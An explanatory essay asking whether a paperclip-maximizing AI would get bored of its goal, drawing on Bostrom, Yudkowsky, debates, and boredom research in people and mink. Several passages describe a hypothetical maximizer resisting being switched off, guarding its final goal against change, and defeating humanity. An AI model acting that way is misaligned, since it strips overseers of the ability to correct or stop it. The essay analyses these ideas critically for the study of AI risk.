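# Would a goal-maximizing AI get bored of a repetitive goal?

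## What does the boredom objection say?

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only final goal, the one thing it wants for its own sake, is for there to be as many paperclips as possible. In the usual telling, it is far more intelligent than any human and turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people, because its goal gives no weight to them. Philosophers and AI researchers use the example to argue that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want something worthless. The boredom objection is the common reply that anything so intelligent would get bored of paperclips and stop.

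The boredom objection sounds better against the version of the paperclip story in which the AI follows orders. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, retells this version, which the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous. A stationery company tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as it can. This AI resembles a worker with a tedious job, and such workers do get bored. An older version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who first mentioned the idea on a futurist mailing list, according to the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. Yudkowsky has since explained that, in his version, the builders give the AI some other goal, but its internal workings settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans, such as making tiny molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. This AI is less like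 a worker with a tedious job, because it makes the squiggles out of its own desire for them and not because anyone asked.

### Some terms

An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action it expects to yield the most of what it values. Suppose a paperclip maximizer can either make 400 paperclips for certain or take an even chance of making 1,000 or none. The gamble yields 500 paperclips on average, so the maximizer takes it. If it faces the same choice a million times, it gambles every time, because the average doesn't depend on how often it has gambled before.

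An instrumental goal is something an agent wants only because it serves another goal. The paperclip maximizer has one final goal but may have thousands of instrumental ones, such as getting steel, factories and electricity, and not being switched off. It will revise these constantly as it learns more.

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward, a number its designers attach to the results they want. Brown's *Screaming in a windowless van* describes how game-playing systems of this type worked. One string of numbers represented the state of the world, and another represented the actions available in that state. Over tens of millions of trials, another network tracked which moves had brought the program closest to its goal, and this record changed how the program chose its actions.

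Such a learner has to divide its effort between exploiting the best option it knows and exploring options whose value is uncertain. A paperclip maximizer exploits when it runs its best machine and explores when it tests a new one. The Effective Altruism Forum post *exploration vs exploitation* describes a very simple rule in which the agent acts at random with some probability and otherwise takes the best action it knows. That probability shrinks as the agent learns.

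A language model is a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making one prediction after another. Companies train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Salib and Goldstein (2025) argue in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers* that these models, which are the AIs most people have met, differ from the AIs in the classic arguments, which pursued arbitrary and barely comprehensible goals. How a language model behaves when given dull work is therefore only indirect evidence about a paperclip maximizer.

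### Can any intelligence have any goal?

The objection conflicts with what *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi forever, or maximize paperclips. He thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values.

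Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so the same search for the best plan can serve any end. He allows a few exceptions. A very stupid system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

He also sets aside whether a dull goal is irrational in some richer sense. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. That man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and anyone trying to predict his actions should assume that he is. Similarly, showing that the sand-counter's goal is unreasonable would not show that it will stop counting.

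Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. It contradicts the claim that no intelligent mind could keep at one task forever, and a single possible counterexample would refute that claim. But the thesis doesn't rule out the weaker claim that the AIs people actually build will probably have something like boredom, since a mind that gets bored is also possible. Bostrom himself notes that a logically possible combination of intelligence and goals isn't necessarily easy to build.

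Not everyone has accepted the framework. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) argues that Bostrom's companion thesis, that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same instrumental goals, is too unclear to have predicted much. Arepo had argued in an earlier essay that the orthogonality thesis carries no weight either.

### The argument, step by step

Spelled out, the boredom objection runs like this:

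1. An intelligent mind that does one thing over and over gets bored.
2. Boredom makes it drop or change its goal.
3. So the AI would stop before it did great harm.

The objection requires only that the AI have functional boredom, which is any process that pushes an agent from a familiar activity towards another, whether or not the agent feels anything. The AI need not have felt boredom, the unpleasant state of being unengaged and wanting to do something else.

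People sometimes confuse the boredom objection with the claim that the AI would reflect on its goal and judge it pointless. Boredom comes from repetition, whereas that claim is about the goal's worth and would apply equally to a varied but pointless goal.

### Why would an intelligent mind get bored?

The simplest defense of premise 1 is that all minds feel boredom. Everyone who has considered the question has been bored, so it is easy to assume this without noticing. Bostrom warns against generalizing from human minds to all minds. He argues that human minds form a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different only because people compare them with other humans, and an AI could differ from both of them much more than they differ from each other.

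Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the danger of superhuman AI, say they often hear the boredom objection. They answer it in *Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page of the book's online supplement, using the example of an AI that tries to make as many tiny titanium cubes as possible. They argue that the AI would not get bored by default, because caring about fun is an accident of human biology and ancestry, not something every mind must do. They add that even if an AI did get bored, it would not be bored by the same things as a human.

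The fallback seems more useful than the main answer because it still works if AIs turn out to have some kind of boredom. An AI might tire of everything except cubes. The main answer has less support. Yudkowsky and Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that an AI would care about having fun, but the only reason they give on the page is that human values are contingent. That is a good reason to doubt that boredom is guaranteed, though it doesn't settle how likely boredom is in a machine that has learned from billions of pages of human writing.

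Another defense of premise 1 appeals to learning rather than feelings. A learner that only exploits will stay with the first tolerable option it finds, so every good learner must have something that makes it try others, and perhaps that something should be called boredom. Geana and colleagues (2016), in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, propose that boredom is a signal for balancing exploration and exploitation. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* that autonomous learning machines would need boredom.

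Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He agrees that any rational agent must weigh exploring against exploiting, but denies that it must therefore get bored. Human boredom is one way to make an agent explore, and an agent could instead test a new machine whenever the test looked worthwhile. The argument also has a problem as a reply to the paperclip story. A paperclip maximizer explores to find better ways of making paperclips, so even if this exploration counts as boredom, the AI remains as devoted to paperclips as before.

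The remaining defense is that a great intellect would find such a goal beneath it. Lumpenspace, a blogger and accelerationist (someone who wants AI to advance faster), made this case in May 2026 in *AI Superseding Humanity is a GOOD Thing?!*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. The host, Liron Shapira, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2050 at about half, asked him whether a universe tiled with tiny paperclips would have much value. Lumpenspace said of course not, but that no intelligence able to overcome humans would create one because "It's boring."

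Shapira asked him to imagine a program that can plot a strategy for any goal and has been told to pursue paperclips. He then asked at what point, after 20 years of this, the program would stop and say it was getting bored. "I didn't program boredom into the system," Shapira said.

Lumpenspace's answer shifted from boredom to whether the AI Shapira described could exist. He said that goals become more varied and easier to change as complexity rises from a thermostat to an ant, a mouse, a cat and a person. Somewhere around primates, or perhaps crows, he argued, animals begin to examine their goals and revise them. Among people, he added, the cleverest tend to be the most curious. He thought Shapira was describing a creature with "godlike means" and "insect-like ends", and that no such creature exists. When Shapira asked whether the program would necessarily stop itself, Lumpenspace said no,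 because such an agent would never exist. In the everyday objection, by contrast, the AI starts making paperclips, gets tired of them and gives up.

Lumpenspace's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Shapira cited Jiro, the sushi chef in the film *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, as an intelligent man who wants only to make perfect sushi. Lumpenspace replied that nobody can imagine the mathematician John von Neumann setting out to be the world's best at sudoku. Shapira granted some correlation between talent and interesting goals, but thought it a poor thing to stake human survival on. Neither of them mentioned that everything in the line of animals, apart from the thermostat, evolved. The trend may therefore reflect how evolution builds clever animals rather than what intelligence requires.

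He also argued from competition that whoever understands the world better beats rivals who pursue something else. But the paperclip maximizer would pursue understanding too. In the Alignment Forum entry, it works hard to raise its own intelligence, purely because a smarter AI makes more paperclips. Competition gives an agent an instrumental reason to become smarter, but no reason to stop wanting paperclips.

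### Did Goertzel say that an AI would get bored?

Readers often credit a similar view to Ben Goertzel, who researches artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In 2012 he had a written debate about AI risk with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied AGI safety.

In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel begins by agreeing with much of what Bostrom would say. He defines intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, whatever those goals are, and finds this definition useful in his own engineering. But he also has an intuitive feeling that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse is, in some sense, a stupid goal, one "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replies that the goal is stupid by the standard of Goertzel's own goals. Goertzel would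 have the same intuition whether or not an agent with different goals had any reason to care.

The argument about boredom started with a remark by Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012). He says that the orthogonality thesis may be true "in principle", but that what matters is which combinations of mind and goal are likely in practice. He suggests that calculating pi may not require superintelligence, and so may be a very unlikely goal for a superintelligence to have. He says that if someone tried to build a superintelligence with that goal and connected it to the real world, the goal would very probably get subverted, and the AI would end up with a "less idiotic" one.

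A commenter below the dialogue took this as an appeal to boredom and answered with a long list of things that people happily do with pi for years. A second commenter called that a straw man and pointed out that Goertzel never mentions boredom. The second commenter is right about the wording. Goertzel claims that clever minds and foolish goals will seldom go together, which is a claim about probability. He does not describe an AI tiring of calculating pi, and he does not explain what would subvert its goal.

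Goertzel says Bostrom offers no evidence for his claim that simple-minded superintelligences would be easier to build, which is a fair complaint. Goertzel also acknowledges that reason is far weaker than intuition in his own case, as it is in Muehlhauser's.

Other skeptics do not appeal to boredom. O'Connell does not believe the paperclip story and treats it as an example of rationalism that becomes a kind of madness when taken to extremes. The theme of Erik J. Larson's essay in Engelsberg Ideas, *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), is that such thought experiments reveal more about human intuitions and fears than about AI. If so, the boredom objection has the same weakness as the story, since it too starts from how the work would seem to a human.

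### Would boredom make it stop?

Even if premise 1 is true and the AI does get bored, premise 2 still needs an argument. A student who is bored with one textbook may pick up another and want to pass the exam as much as ever. Similarly, an AI bored with one paperclip design could switch to a new design or spend a century mining. Boredom would end the danger only if the AI got bored with its final goal.

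Bostrom argues that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its present final goals from changing, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. A paperclip maximizer that foresaw losing interest in paperclips would expect fewer paperclips to exist as a result, so it would try to prevent the loss of interest. Muehlhauser put this point to Goertzel, asking why a system would decide that its goal was stupid and then change it. Goertzel replied, in the second part of their dialogue, that it may not be useful to describe what a superhuman mind does as optimizing anything.

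Bostrom lists some exceptions. An agent might change its final goals to earn others' trust, because others have preferences about its goals, or to free the storage taken up by a goal that hardly ever matters. It might also have a final goal about what sort of agent to be. This last exception could allow for boredom if the AI wanted variety in its life as well as paperclips, though such an AI would not strictly be a paperclip maximizer. Bostrom's argument also has a gap, because an AI with a reason to guard its goal may still be unable to. People do not choose to be bored, and a badly built AI might drift away from paperclips without deciding to.

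Step 3 also assumes that boredom would set in early enough to benefit people. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* describes a maximizer that puts much of its early effort into finding efficient methods and may not begin making paperclips until after a long phase of gathering resources. That early work is varied, and includes research, invention, engineering and, in most versions of the story, defeating humanity. The repetitive work comes later, so an AI with exactly the human kind of boredom might stay interested throughout the dangerous phase and get bored only when there was nobody left to benefit.

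## What is boredom for, and why did it evolve?

Whether an AI would get bored depends partly on what boredom does in minds known to have it. Psychologists disagree about how boredom works, but many now think it is useful because it gets people to stop doing one thing and try another.

### What counts as boredom?

Felt boredom and functional boredom, the push towards another activity, don't have to occur together. A guard watching an empty corridor can feel bored even though he isn't free to leave. A program that lowers the score of any action it has just repeated has functional boredom but doesn't have to feel anything. In people the two usually occur together, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other.

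Several states besides boredom can make someone stop a task. Suppose a cook has been shelling peas for three hours. If she is fatigued, she will do better after a rest. If she has habituated to the smell of the peas, she has stopped noticing it because her response faded with repetition. If she has been eating as she works, she may be satiated, so that another pea is worth little to her, though she might happily go on shelling. If she is bored, she wants to be doing something else, whereas if she is apathetic, she doesn't want to do anything.

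Apathy is the easiest of these to confuse with boredom. *In search of boredom* (2023), by the psychologist James Danckert and the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou, says that bored people are typically restless and agitated, and that someone who can't get off the couch is more likely apathetic. Physical measurements don't settle who is bored, since some studies find high arousal in bored people and others low. This is one reason Danckert and Elpidorou prefer to describe boredom by what it does, which is a kind of description that could also fit an animal or a machine.

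### Is boredom a sign that time has better uses?

In 2013 the psychologist Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed that mental effort feels unpleasant because it signals an opportunity cost, the value of whatever else a person could be doing. Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, expressed this idea mathematically and used it to distinguish boredom from fatigue. They propose that both feelings track the value of giving up some reward now to choose better later. Fatigue tracks the value of pausing to process information the brain already has, perhaps by replaying past experiences, while boredom tracks the value of learning something new.

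They write the value of an action as

total value = Q + VOI

where Q is the reward the agent expects from the action and VOI, the value of information, is the extra reward it can expect from later choices because of what the action teaches it. A bored agent is one whose current task has a lower total value than something else it could be doing.

The value of information (VOI) is roughly how much the information would improve an agent's choice, multiplied by the number of times the agent expects to face that choice again. Finding out which of two cafés makes better coffee is worth something on the first day of a holiday and almost nothing on the last.

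Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. One always pays 1 point. The other starts at 0, and on every turn its payout goes up or down by 1 at random, whether or not anyone plays it. The second machine's expected payout is always 0, so an agent that considered only expected reward would never play it. But after two turns there is a 25% chance that it pays more than 1, and after 100 turns the chance is about 46%. If the agent tries it and finds that it pays 10, it can stay there. If it pays minus 10, the agent loses 11 points compared with the steady machine and goes back. Eventually the second machine is worth trying, even though the steady machine's payout hasn't changed. Agrawal and colleagues think boredom similarly grows during a repetitive task because the longer someone does one thing, the less they know about what the alternatives now offer.

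If boredom reflects opportunity cost, people should be more bored when their alternatives are more attractive. In one experiment that Danckert and Elpidorou describe, some people sat in an empty room with only their thoughts, while others sat in a room with things to do, including a half-finished Lego puzzle, but were not allowed to touch them. The second group was more bored.

Danckert and Elpidorou don't think opportunity cost is enough to explain boredom. Tiredness and effort also signal that time might be better spent elsewhere, but neither is the same as boredom. The theory also doesn't explain why people who are bored most of the time so often fail to start anything else, even though it implies that they have the strongest reason to.

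### How much does learning matter?

If boredom pushes people from exploiting to exploring, they should be most bored when they have nothing left to learn. Geana and colleagues tested this with three experiments in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*. In the first, 25 Princeton students guessed numbers between 0 and 100 and earned more points for closer guesses. In some games, the numbers clustered around an average that the students could learn. In others, every number was equally likely, so practice didn't help. In a third kind of game, the screen showed the number before the student guessed it.

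The students found the games that gave away the answer the most boring, the random games less boring, and the learnable games the least boring. This is a problem for the theory that boredom is simply a desire for novelty, because the random games were harder to predict than the learnable ones. Similarly, a lecture in a language the listener doesn't speak soon becomes dull, even though all of it is new.

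In the second experiment, 20 students could leave a game whenever they liked and get another at random. The session lasted about 50 minutes regardless, so quitting didn't get them home sooner. Points counted towards a cash bonus, and the games that gave away the answer were the easiest way to earn them. But nobody played any game to its limit of 100 turns, and the students left those games sooner than the ones they could learn. They gave up easy points to get away from a task with nothing to learn.

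The result is suggestive, but the giveaway games left the students with almost nothing to do except copy a number, so they may have wanted a challenge rather than information. The write-up also lists 20 students but reports statistics that imply 24.

The third experiment had 40 students play a slot-machine game for 20 minutes. Those who knew they would watch an educational YouTube video afterwards found the game more boring than those who knew they would count the words in an article about mathematical typography. The more bored students also explored more in the longer rounds, trying the machine they knew less about, but exploring couldn't make the video start sooner. Geana and colleagues suggest that people have a general sense of how good their alternatives are and apply it even where it doesn't help.

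### Engagement, attention and meaning

Danckert and Elpidorou's own theory is that boredom regulates engagement, somewhat as hunger regulates eating. A person monitors their level of mental engagement and compares it with a desired level, and boredom is one of the feelings that result when the two don't match. The desired level depends on the person and the occasion, so a detective novel can be engaging enough on the beach but not at work.

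This theory explains why some familiar tasks stay absorbing and why tasks that are too hard can be boring. It also gives a different explanation of the Lego room, which may have raised people's expectations and then disappointed them. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest testing the theory directly by changing how engaging people expect a repetitive task to be and seeing whether their boredom changes. Until someone can measure how much engagement people want separately from how bored they are, the theory risks explaining too much, because one can always say that a bored person wanted more engagement than they got.

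Attention theorists think people get bored when they can't keep their minds on what they are doing. But boredom may also make the mind wander, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. In one long attention test, boredom at the start was unrelated to mistakes. Later, mistakes predicted boredom and boredom predicted further mistakes. Danckert and Elpidorou conclude that it isn't clear which causes which. They also point out that military drone operators report being bored while paying attention.

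Other psychologists argue that a task is boring when the person can't see the point of it. Erin Westgate and Timothy Wilson argue that people get bored when they lack either meaning or attention. In one of their experiments, which Agrawal and colleagues cite, people found the same task less boring when doing it well earned money for charity. A theory based only on learning has trouble explaining this, because the donation gave them nothing more to learn.

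Agrawal and colleagues can explain the charity result, because a task that serves a person's goals has a higher Q, but they acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't explain where the goals come from. Psychologists bore their subjects by having them copy out lists of references, which works because hardly anyone wants them. For an agent that wanted such lists for their own sake, copying them would start with a much higher Q, so it would take a better alternative to make the agent switch.

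### Why would people choose electric shocks?

The most famous boredom experiment, reported in *Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014), may not be about boredom. Students received a sample electric shock, then each spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do except think or press a button that repeated the shock. Of the 42 students who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man pressed it 190 times.

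Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people find being alone with their thoughts so unpleasant that they prefer pain. *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014), a reply by Kieran Fox and colleagues, pointed out that 57% of the students never shocked themselves and only 17% did so more than twice, so nearly everyone spent nearly all of the time just thinking. Data Colada, a blog that re-examines published data, argued that the participants had enjoyed it on the whole. In *Would you fund this movie?* (2014), Wilson and colleagues answered that people hadn't enjoyed it very much, even with time to choose pleasant topics in advance. The average enjoyment rating across the first six studies in *Just think* was about 5 out of 9, close to neutral.

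In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (2022), Eder, Maas and colleagues report a later, more informative series of experiments with 254 people. They adjusted the shock until each person found it slightly painful, and reasoned that someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking would choose the mildest shock available. The first experiment had separate buttons for mild, medium, strong and random shocks, and 62 of 70 people shocked themselves, most of them trying every button. In the third experiment, one button did nothing, but 88% of people still shocked themselves.

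Eder and colleagues think the main motive was curiosity about the shocks. In the two experiments that recorded timing, people pressed the buttons most in the first few minutes and less as time went on, even though their boredom should have been growing. In the second experiment, everyone tried all the shocks beforehand, which should have satisfied some of their curiosity, and a lower share went on to shock themselves (47 of 59). That difference fits the curiosity explanation but is small enough to be due to chance.

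Other experiments are better evidence about boredom because they made people bored on purpose. Danckert and Elpidorou report that bored people gave themselves more shocks than people who had been made sad, so not every bad mood has the same effect. In other studies, people bored with something unpleasant preferred something pleasant, while people bored with something pleasant were drawn to something unpleasant. Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli (2022), in *Same Same but Different*, take this to show that a spell of boredom pushes people towards change and is neither good nor bad for them in itself.

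### Do animals get bored?

An animal can't report being bored, and a caged animal lying still might be bored, apathetic or depressed. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, found a way to tell these apart by what interests the animal. A bored animal should be unusually interested in everything, including things it normally avoids. An apathetic animal should be less interested in everything. An animal that has lost the ability to feel pleasure, a common symptom of depression, should lose interest in treats in particular.

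Meagher and Mason studied 29 mink on a research farm. For about seven months, 16 of them had lived in bare wire cages, while the other 13 had the same kind of cage plus a tunnel to a larger one with running water, shelves and toys. The researchers then presented up to ten things to each mink for five minutes at a time. Some were meant to be unpleasant, such as puffs of air, bobcat urine and the glove handlers used to catch the mink. Others were neutral, such as a scented candle, or attractive, such as a moving toothbrush that mink like to chase.

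The mink from the bare cages were quicker to touch all types of object, including the unpleasant ones. They also spent more time looking at and touching the objects overall, but when Meagher and Mason analyzed each type separately, the difference was clear only for the neutral ones. In a separate test, these mink ate more treats but no more of their ordinary food, so they weren't simply hungrier. The difference in treats eaten did not meet the study's stricter statistical threshold.

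This is good evidence against apathy and depression, and it fits boredom well, though not perfectly. The mink in the better cages had other things to do, which may explain some of their lower interest. On the opportunity-cost theory, that almost supports the boredom explanation, since having better things to do would itself make an animal slower to approach a glove. Meagher and Mason measured functional boredom, and they say they can't be certain the mink felt what a bored person feels.

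They also looked for everyday signs of boredom. Mink that spent more time lying awake tended to be more interested in the objects, and mink that paced up and down tended to be less interested. Neither finding is strong enough to rely on until another study repeats it. If the second is confirmed, repetitive behavior isn't a sign of boredom in mink, and pacing might even relieve it.

### What do people not get bored of?

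A person breathes about 20,000 times a day without getting bored of it. Breathing takes almost no attention, so it hardly interferes with anything else the person could be doing. Someone who had to count every breath might get bored of counting within an hour, because counting takes attention.

Eating stays appealing despite repetition for a different reason, which is that hunger comes back. A person can have enough soup for one evening, which is satiation, or grow tired of soup after a month of it, which is closer to boredom, but neither ends their interest in food for good. Danckert and Elpidorou mention regular family meals as meaningful even though they aren't novel. They also point to flow, the state of being completely absorbed in an activity, which people often reach in tasks they know very well. So the first premise of the boredom objection, that an intelligent mind gets bored of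 doing one thing over and over, is too simple even for humans. Whether a person gets bored depends a lot on the activity and on what else they want.

Some people are also much more prone to boredom than others. They get bored more often and more intensely, and they tend to find life less meaningful. During the pandemic, they were more likely to break social-distancing rules. Danckert and Elpidorou suggest that only a narrow range of activities engages them, or that they misjudge how rewarding an activity is. But Wolff and colleagues note that scores on boredom-proneness questionnaires are only moderately related to how bored people get in a given situation. The questionnaires may partly measure how badly someone copes with boredom rather than how quickly it starts.

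Wolff and colleagues report that boredom changes with age, rising from childhood to early adulthood, then falling, then rising again from around 60. They link this to the range of things a person can do, which grows and later shrinks. This explains the rise in old age but not the rise in the teenage years, when people can do more every year but get more bored.

### Did boredom evolve to make animals explore?

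According to the usual evolutionary explanation, an animal that never left a good berry bush would miss better bushes nearby and be in trouble when the berries ran out. Boredom, an unpleasant feeling that grew as the bush became familiar, would get the animal to look around in time. Wolff and colleagues say boredom's suggested evolutionary function is to drive exploration, but nobody has direct evidence of what boredom did for the ancestors of humans or mink.

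The indirect evidence is decent. Bored people explore more in the laboratory, and mink in bare cages investigate more, which is consistent with boredom being old and widespread among mammals. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a possible mechanism involving norepinephrine, a brain chemical that affects alertness. Raising its level in rodents made them explore more while foraging, but the experiment did not measure boredom.

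Students' willingness to give up points to leave a dull game may also be a clue to why boredom evolved. This habit costs them money in a laboratory with a fixed set of games, but it could be useful in a world with plenty left to discover. Geana and colleagues suggest that people acquire a built-in preference for exploring through evolution or as they grow up. Their experiments can't show which, because a student has had about 20 years to learn that trying new things is often worthwhile.

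Comparing species would be a stronger test. If boredom evolved to drive exploration, it should be strongest in animals that gain the most from exploring. Meagher and Mason suggest using their method to find out whether generalists such as raccoons and wolves, which live off whatever they can find, are especially prone to boredom in captivity.

### Would machines that learn need boredom?

Elpidorou drew on this research when he made a case for machine boredom in Scientific American in December 2020. His premises were that smarter and more autonomous machines will probably get bored and that, judging by how humans respond to boredom, people should worry about what such machines would do.

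To support the first premise, he argues that boredom is a function that alerts an agent when its situation is less engaging than it expected, then pushes it to look for something else. If boredom is this function, any machine that performs it is bored. He thinks an autonomous learner needs this function because otherwise it might sit idle, learn the same fact repeatedly, or be endlessly amused by one stimulus. He adds that some AI researchers are already trying to build boredom into machines for this reason.

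To support the second premise, he lists things people have done out of boredom, including setting forests on fire, stealing a tank and committing mass murder. A superintelligent AI might be especially hard to satisfy, because its need for engagement could grow faster than its opportunities for it. He concludes that people who plan to confine such an AI would also have to keep it entertained. He doesn't claim that any of this is certain, and says it would be foolish to insist that future machines must experience boredom.

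He later repeated this view in *Philosophy of the blasé*, from the University of Louisville, saying that animals can be bored, though perhaps not in the way humans are, and that some autonomous AI systems could be in the future. Bogdan (2023) goes further in *Is Boredom an Indicator on the way to Singularity of Artificial Intelligence?* and hypothesizes that only systems that can be bored are intelligent.

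The weakest step in the argument is the claim that learners need boredom, which Yudkowsky had already disputed. People get bored, and their boredom goes along with exploring, but this doesn't show that every learner must have it. Agrawal and colleagues' mathematics supports Yudkowsky here, because their agent explores just by picking the option with the highest total value. The agent needs an estimate of what it might learn, but the equations don't require that estimate to be unpleasant.

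Elpidorou could reply that this comparison is itself a form of boredom. It is one in the broad functional sense, since it moves the agent off a familiar activity. But his second premise relies on how humans behave when bored, and bored humans are trying to escape an unpleasant feeling. If "boredom" means any process that makes a machine try something new, learning machines very probably have it, but the behavior of human arsonists is little evidence of what those machines will do. The arsonists are relevant only if machine boredom is close enough to human boredom, and the needs of learning alone don't show that machines will have boredom of that kind.

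In Danckert and Elpidorou's theory, an agent can be bored only if it has some expectation of how engaged it ought to be and compares its actual engagement with that. People have such an expectation. A paperclip maximizer has a preference about the number of paperclips, but it could be bored only if someone also gave it a preference about how interesting the work is, or if its training produced one by accident.

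## Can a mind want one repetitive thing and never tire of it?

Philosophers writing about happiness, meaning and death have invented several characters who want one dull thing for its own sake, or who live so long that everything becomes dull. Though these philosophers weren't writing about machines, their characters are a good test of the intuition that an intelligent mind would have to get bored.

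### Is repetition enough to cause boredom?

In Greek myth, the gods punish Sisyphus by making him roll a stone up a hill forever, and it rolls back down each time he gets it to the top. In *The Meaning of Life* (1967), the philosopher Richard Taylor uses this as a picture of a meaningless life. He then imagines that the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that gives him a compulsive desire to roll stones. Sisyphus now thinks he is in heaven, even though getting a stone to the top satisfies him only for a moment before he is restless to roll another.

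In both versions, Sisyphus rolls the same stone up the same hill the same number of times. The first Sisyphus is bored and might be glad to die, while the second has exactly what he wants. So repetition doesn't have to be boring. It also matters whether Sisyphus wants to do what he is repeating, and whether the desire comes back. If the gods had made him want to roll one stone to the top just once, the first trip would have satisfied that desire.

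Taylor also imagines a Sisyphus who hates rolling stones but wants to build a beautiful temple out of them. After ages of miserable work, he finishes it and can rest and admire it for eternity. Taylor calls this rest after the work "infinite boredom".

A paperclip maximizer resembles the temple-builder more than the happy stone-roller. The stone-roller wants to be rolling stones, so he would be upset if a conveyor belt replaced him. The paperclip maximizer wants paperclips to exist and doesn't mind what makes them, so it would install the conveyor belt itself. Unlike a temple, though, its project isn't finished as long as there is matter left to use. The temple-builder also shows that an agent can find its work tedious and keep going for ages because it wants the result.

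Many people feel that something is still wrong with the happy Sisyphus. Taylor at first thinks the gods' gift adds no meaning to Sisyphus's life, but by the end of the essay he decides that wanting to do what one is doing is the only meaning anyone has. His later essay in Philosophy Now, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, takes the stricter view that only creative lives are meaningful. Susan Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, argues that for their lives to be meaningful, people must love what they do and it must be worth loving. Hauskeller (2016) explains in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* that she thinks even a Sisyphus who found rolling stones completely fulfilling would not have a meaningful life.

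Wolf's complaint is about the worth of Sisyphus's life, not whether he will get tired of rolling stones. The two are easy to confuse, but we can separate them by keeping the repetition and changing the worth. Suppose every stone he gets to the top saves a child's life. The rolling is just as monotonous, but it seems less strange that he would want to do it forever. If so, at least part of the original unease was about the pointlessness of the task.

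### Can a clever person want something dull?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), the political philosopher John Rawls describes a man whose only pleasure is counting the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is also a gifted mathematician who earns his living by solving difficult problems. He is a stronger counterexample than Sisyphus to the idea that boredom comes with intelligence, because Sisyphus doesn't need to be clever to roll stones.

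Rawls believes that a person's good depends on the rational plan of life that suits their nature. If a man can enjoy nothing but counting blades of grass, and nobody can change him, then a rational plan for him centers on counting grass, and Rawls accepts that this is good for him.

The grass-counter is a small-scale version of the creature Lumpenspace thought could not exist, one with impressive abilities and a trivial final goal. Mathematics is only an instrumental goal for him. If he became twice as good at it, he could work half as many hours and count more grass.

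Rawls admits that he would be surprised to meet such a person, and would first look for another explanation, such as a neurotic wish to avoid people, because he believes in what he calls the Aristotelian Principle. It holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex or they have developed the ability further. For example, people who can do both usually prefer chess to checkers and algebra to arithmetic. Rawls suggests that complex activities are more enjoyable partly because they satisfy a desire for variety and novelty.

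If the Aristotelian Principle were true of every intelligent mind, it would be good support for the boredom objection. The grass-counter would gradually come to love the mathematics and neglect the lawns. But Rawls presents it as a human tendency that other inclinations can override. He also thinks it probably has an evolutionary explanation, since natural selection must have favored creatures that enjoyed stretching their abilities. An AI would not inherit this tendency, although it might acquire something similar if its designers wanted it to or it learned from enough human writing.

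Even people don't make everything they do more complicated. Rawls points out that they tie their shoelaces in the ordinary way because they have only so many hours in a day, though a prisoner with nothing better to do might invent new ways of doing it. A paperclip maximizer would treat nearly every task the way people treat tying their shoelaces. It would have no reason to make steel more intricately unless that produced more paperclips.

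### Do pleasures run out?

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that even someone with ordinary, varied human interests would eventually exhaust them. In a 1973 essay, he discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Her father, physician to a sixteenth-century emperor, tested an elixir of life on her. She is 342 and has in effect been 42 for three centuries. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, so she refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

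Williams explains her boredom using what he calls categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a novel can be one. Wanting painkillers usually isn't, because someone can want them for as long as she is alive without wanting to stay alive. Williams argues that only so many things can matter to a person with a particular character, and that given enough time, they will all have happened and she will have no categorical desires left. He thinks this would happen to any human being who lived forever.

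John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that some pleasures can be repeated without end. He distinguishes these from pleasures that exhaust themselves, according to the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020). Someone who climbs a mountain to prove she can do it may never want to climb it again, but will probably want another good meal. The philosopher Corliss Lamont similarly wrote that he had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it.

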